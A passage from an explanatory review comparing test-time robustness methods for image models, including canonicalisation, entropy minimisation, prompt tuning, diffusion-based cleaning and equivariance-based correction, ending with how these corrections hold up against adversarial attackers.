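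Combining augmentation with canonicalisation doesn't always help. In Kim and colleagues' heat-equation experiment, their search method TIED had a slightly larger error with the network trained on augmented data than with the original one. Augmentation had made the network less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the search could not make up for that.

Training takes a lot of computing time but is done once, while a search has to be run on every image. At the speeds Kim and colleagues report for affine distortions with the generative energy, TIED could correct about 430,000 digits in the 36 hours it took to train an equivariant network, and FoCal's search could correct about 51,000. Searching is quicker for a small test, but a service that processes millions of images would save computing time by training.

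### The need to know the transformation

Singhal and colleagues object to retraining mainly because someone has to choose the transformations beforehand. If a model trained for rotation later has to handle images with a colour cast, it must be trained again, which takes a lot of compute for a model the size of CLIP. The range of transformations is also a guess, and they cite evidence that a badly chosen range lowers accuracy for some classes. They add that robustness learned from augmentation is weaker for classes with few training examples. Equivariant networks have a more basic limit, because changes of viewpoint don't form a group that could be built into an architecture.

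The search needs the same information, because the user has to choose what to vary and how far. In Lindner and colleagues' main tests, the search used the same kinds and ranges of distortion that produced the test images.

Canonicalisation lets a user decide how to handle a distortion after the model has been trained. For example, a user can add a contrast search to a finished system in an afternoon, without changing the classifier, and remove it if it does harm. This is useful when the model belongs to someone else or serves many purposes. If the user knows the distortions before training and has the resources to retrain, the advantage largely disappears, and Lindner and colleagues themselves write that augmentation can then be preferable.

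The argument about rare classes partly applies to FoCal too. CLIP and Stable Diffusion also learned from web images, which include few pictures of unusual objects, so their scores are probably less reliable for an obscure medical instrument than for a dog.

### Adapting the model to the image

Test-time adaptation tries to avoid naming the transformation. It changes the model slightly in response to unlabelled test images, often by making its predictions more confident. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities $p_c$:

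$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The program computes the gradient of $H$ with respect to some of the model's parameters, often just those that rescale its internal features, and adjusts them slightly to reduce $H$.

Minimising entropy can reinforce a mistake. Suppose CLIP gives a sideways dog 45% for "bench", 40% for "dog" and 15% for "chair". If the program could adjust the three logits directly, the first step would raise "bench" about two and a half times as much as "dog", because entropy falls fastest when the most probable label gains, whether or not it is correct. Updating on a whole batch can help if the clear images in it move the parameters in a useful direction, but no single adjustment suits every image in a batch that mixes sideways, dark and normal photographs.

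Prompt tuning is a version designed for models such as CLIP. It replaces the words around the class name, such as "a photo of a", with adjustable lists of numbers. For each test image, the program makes several altered copies, usually crops, and keeps those on which CLIP is most confident. It then adjusts the numbers to lower the entropy of CLIP's average prediction across the copies it kept. Finally, it classifies the original image with the new prompt and resets the prompt before the next image.

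Prompt tuning changes only the text side, so the image's embedding stays the same. The adjusted prompt could in principle come to mean something like "a sideways photo of a", but it is still trained to raise confidence, which Schmidt and Stober found could rise when a picture was turned the wrong way. Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Lindner and colleagues included entropy minimisation or prompt tuning in their comparisons, so their results don't show how these methods compare with canonicalisation on rotated or badly lit photographs.

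A different signal comes from Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Perception through Equivariance*. Their aim is to protect a model from pictures that someone has altered to deceive it. They leave the model alone and make small changes to the pixels until its internal features respond consistently to transformations. For a picture $x$, a network $F$ and transformations $g_1$ to $g_K$, they try to increase

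$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \cos\big(g_i^{-1}F(g_i(x)),\ F(x)\big)$$

With a left–right flip, for example, the program runs the network on the flipped picture, flips the features back and compares them with the original picture's features. The method uses eight transformations, including resizing, colour changes and rotations of up to 15 degrees, and usually takes 20 steps.

Correcting images by enforcing consistency under transformations is probably a poor fit for sideways photographs. Mao and colleagues tested the transformations separately on pictures of city streets altered to fool a segmentation model. Correction based on resizing gave a segmentation score of 26.0, compared with 17.0 for small rotations and 8.6 for 90-degree rotations. They explain that segmentation models aren't equivariant to large rotations even on clean pictures, so enforcing consistency under those rotations provides little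 useful information for the correction. Canonicalisation avoids this problem because it doesn't require the model to interpret the sideways view correctly.

### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

FoCal uses a diffusion model only to score pictures, but the same kind of model can also repair them. The repair method adds a moderate amount of noise to the input, which the model then removes step by step. The noise hides small defects, and the model fills in details that look normal. The user doesn't have to specify what was wrong with the picture.

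What this can repair depends on the amount of noise. In the formula given earlier for noisy pictures, $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$ scales the picture by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a defect of 0.03 is about ten times smaller than the noise, so the model has little chance of reproducing it. But the broad layout survives, so a sideways dog is still visibly sideways, and the model will restore its fur and ears in that position. Enough noise to hide the dog's orientation would also hide most of the dog, and the model would generate a new picture. An overall colour cast is similarly hard to remove, since it affects large areas that remain visible under moderate noise.

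Kim and colleagues make a related distinction between restoring data and searching over transformations. Generative restoration works in the space of all images, so restoring a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels means choosing 150,528 numbers, while correcting an in-plane rotation means choosing only an angle. The restored picture also need not be a transformed version of the input, so the restoration model may remove or invent an object, as the night-to-day translators did, whereas a search over rotations can err only in the angle it picks.

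FoCal loses this protection when it generates candidates with a 3D generator or a relighting model. For rotation, contrast and colour, the restriction to one family of transformations is an advantage if the user has specified the right one. Diffusion-based cleaning looks more suitable for an unknown mixture of noise, blur and compression damage, because there is no short list of candidates to search.

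### Images made to deceive

Canonicalisation is mainly meant for accidental changes, such as a tilted camera or a dim lamp. Security requires a different test, because an attacker can look for the change that makes a system fail. Suppose a classifier labels every photograph correctly at seven of eight rotations. Its average accuracy across the eight is 87.5%, but an attacker who can choose the rotation can reduce it to zero.

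Exact canonicalisation helps against this limited opponent. If all four quarter-turns lead to the same canonical view, the choice of turn does not affect the answer. The protection ends when the opponent can also alter pixels, because changing the ranking of the candidates may be enough to make the program select a view that the classifier gets wrong. FoCal adds CLIP and often Stable Diffusion to the system, and an opponent can study both because their weights are public.

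Singhal and colleagues report no test against an attacker who targets the selection step. Results on rotated or recoloured photographs don't measure robustness to such an attack, because those changes weren't chosen to exploit the energy function.

Mao and colleagues did run such a test on their own method, which, like canonicalisation, corrects the input and leaves the model unchanged. The attacks made pixel changes too small to notice easily. In the table, the informed attacker knows about the correction and takes it into account. Where they tried more than one informed attack, the figure is for the most damaging one.

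| Test | Clean, no correction | Clean, corrected | Attacked, no correction | Attacked, corrected | Informed attacker, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets, segmentation (mIoU) | 58.3 | 38.0 | 1.3 | 30.8 | 11.6 |
| PASCAL VOC photographs, segmentation (mIoU) | 69.5 | 56.6 | 6.5 | 43.5 | 25.7 |
| COCO photographs, segmentation (mIoU) | 63.0 | 44.7 | 2.6 | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| COCO photographs, outlining single objects (mask AP) | 34.5 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 9.9 |
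| ImageNet, classifier trained to resist attacks (accuracy) | 51.5% | 49.3% | 26.5% | 32.2% | 30.4% |

Correction helped in every row, but much less against an informed attacker. On city streets, the gain fell from 29 points to 10. Correction also lowered the score on clean images by 20 points in the same test. In the last row, where the classifier had already been trained to resist attacks, correction did the least damage to clean images but also added the least protection. Retraining and correction therefore work together here, as they may in FoCal's small CIFAR10 test.

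Mao and colleagues could avoid the loss on clean images by limiting how far the correction may change each pixel. In a separate test with a street-scene segmenter trained to resist attacks, a tight limit caused no loss on clean images but gained only 0.4 points against the informed attacker. Another option is to correct only the images that look attacked, much like the gates for rotation. This saves time, since the full correction takes about 1.6 seconds per image, compared with 0.016 for an ordinary run, but an informed attacker could also attack the detector.

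The numbers don't apply to FoCal, which selects a view instead of adjusting pixels. But the drop between the last two columns shows why a defence needs testing against an attacker who knows how it works. Such a test of FoCal would let the attacker use its energy function to design small pixel changes, then measure how often the chosen view changes and how much accuracy the downstream model loses.
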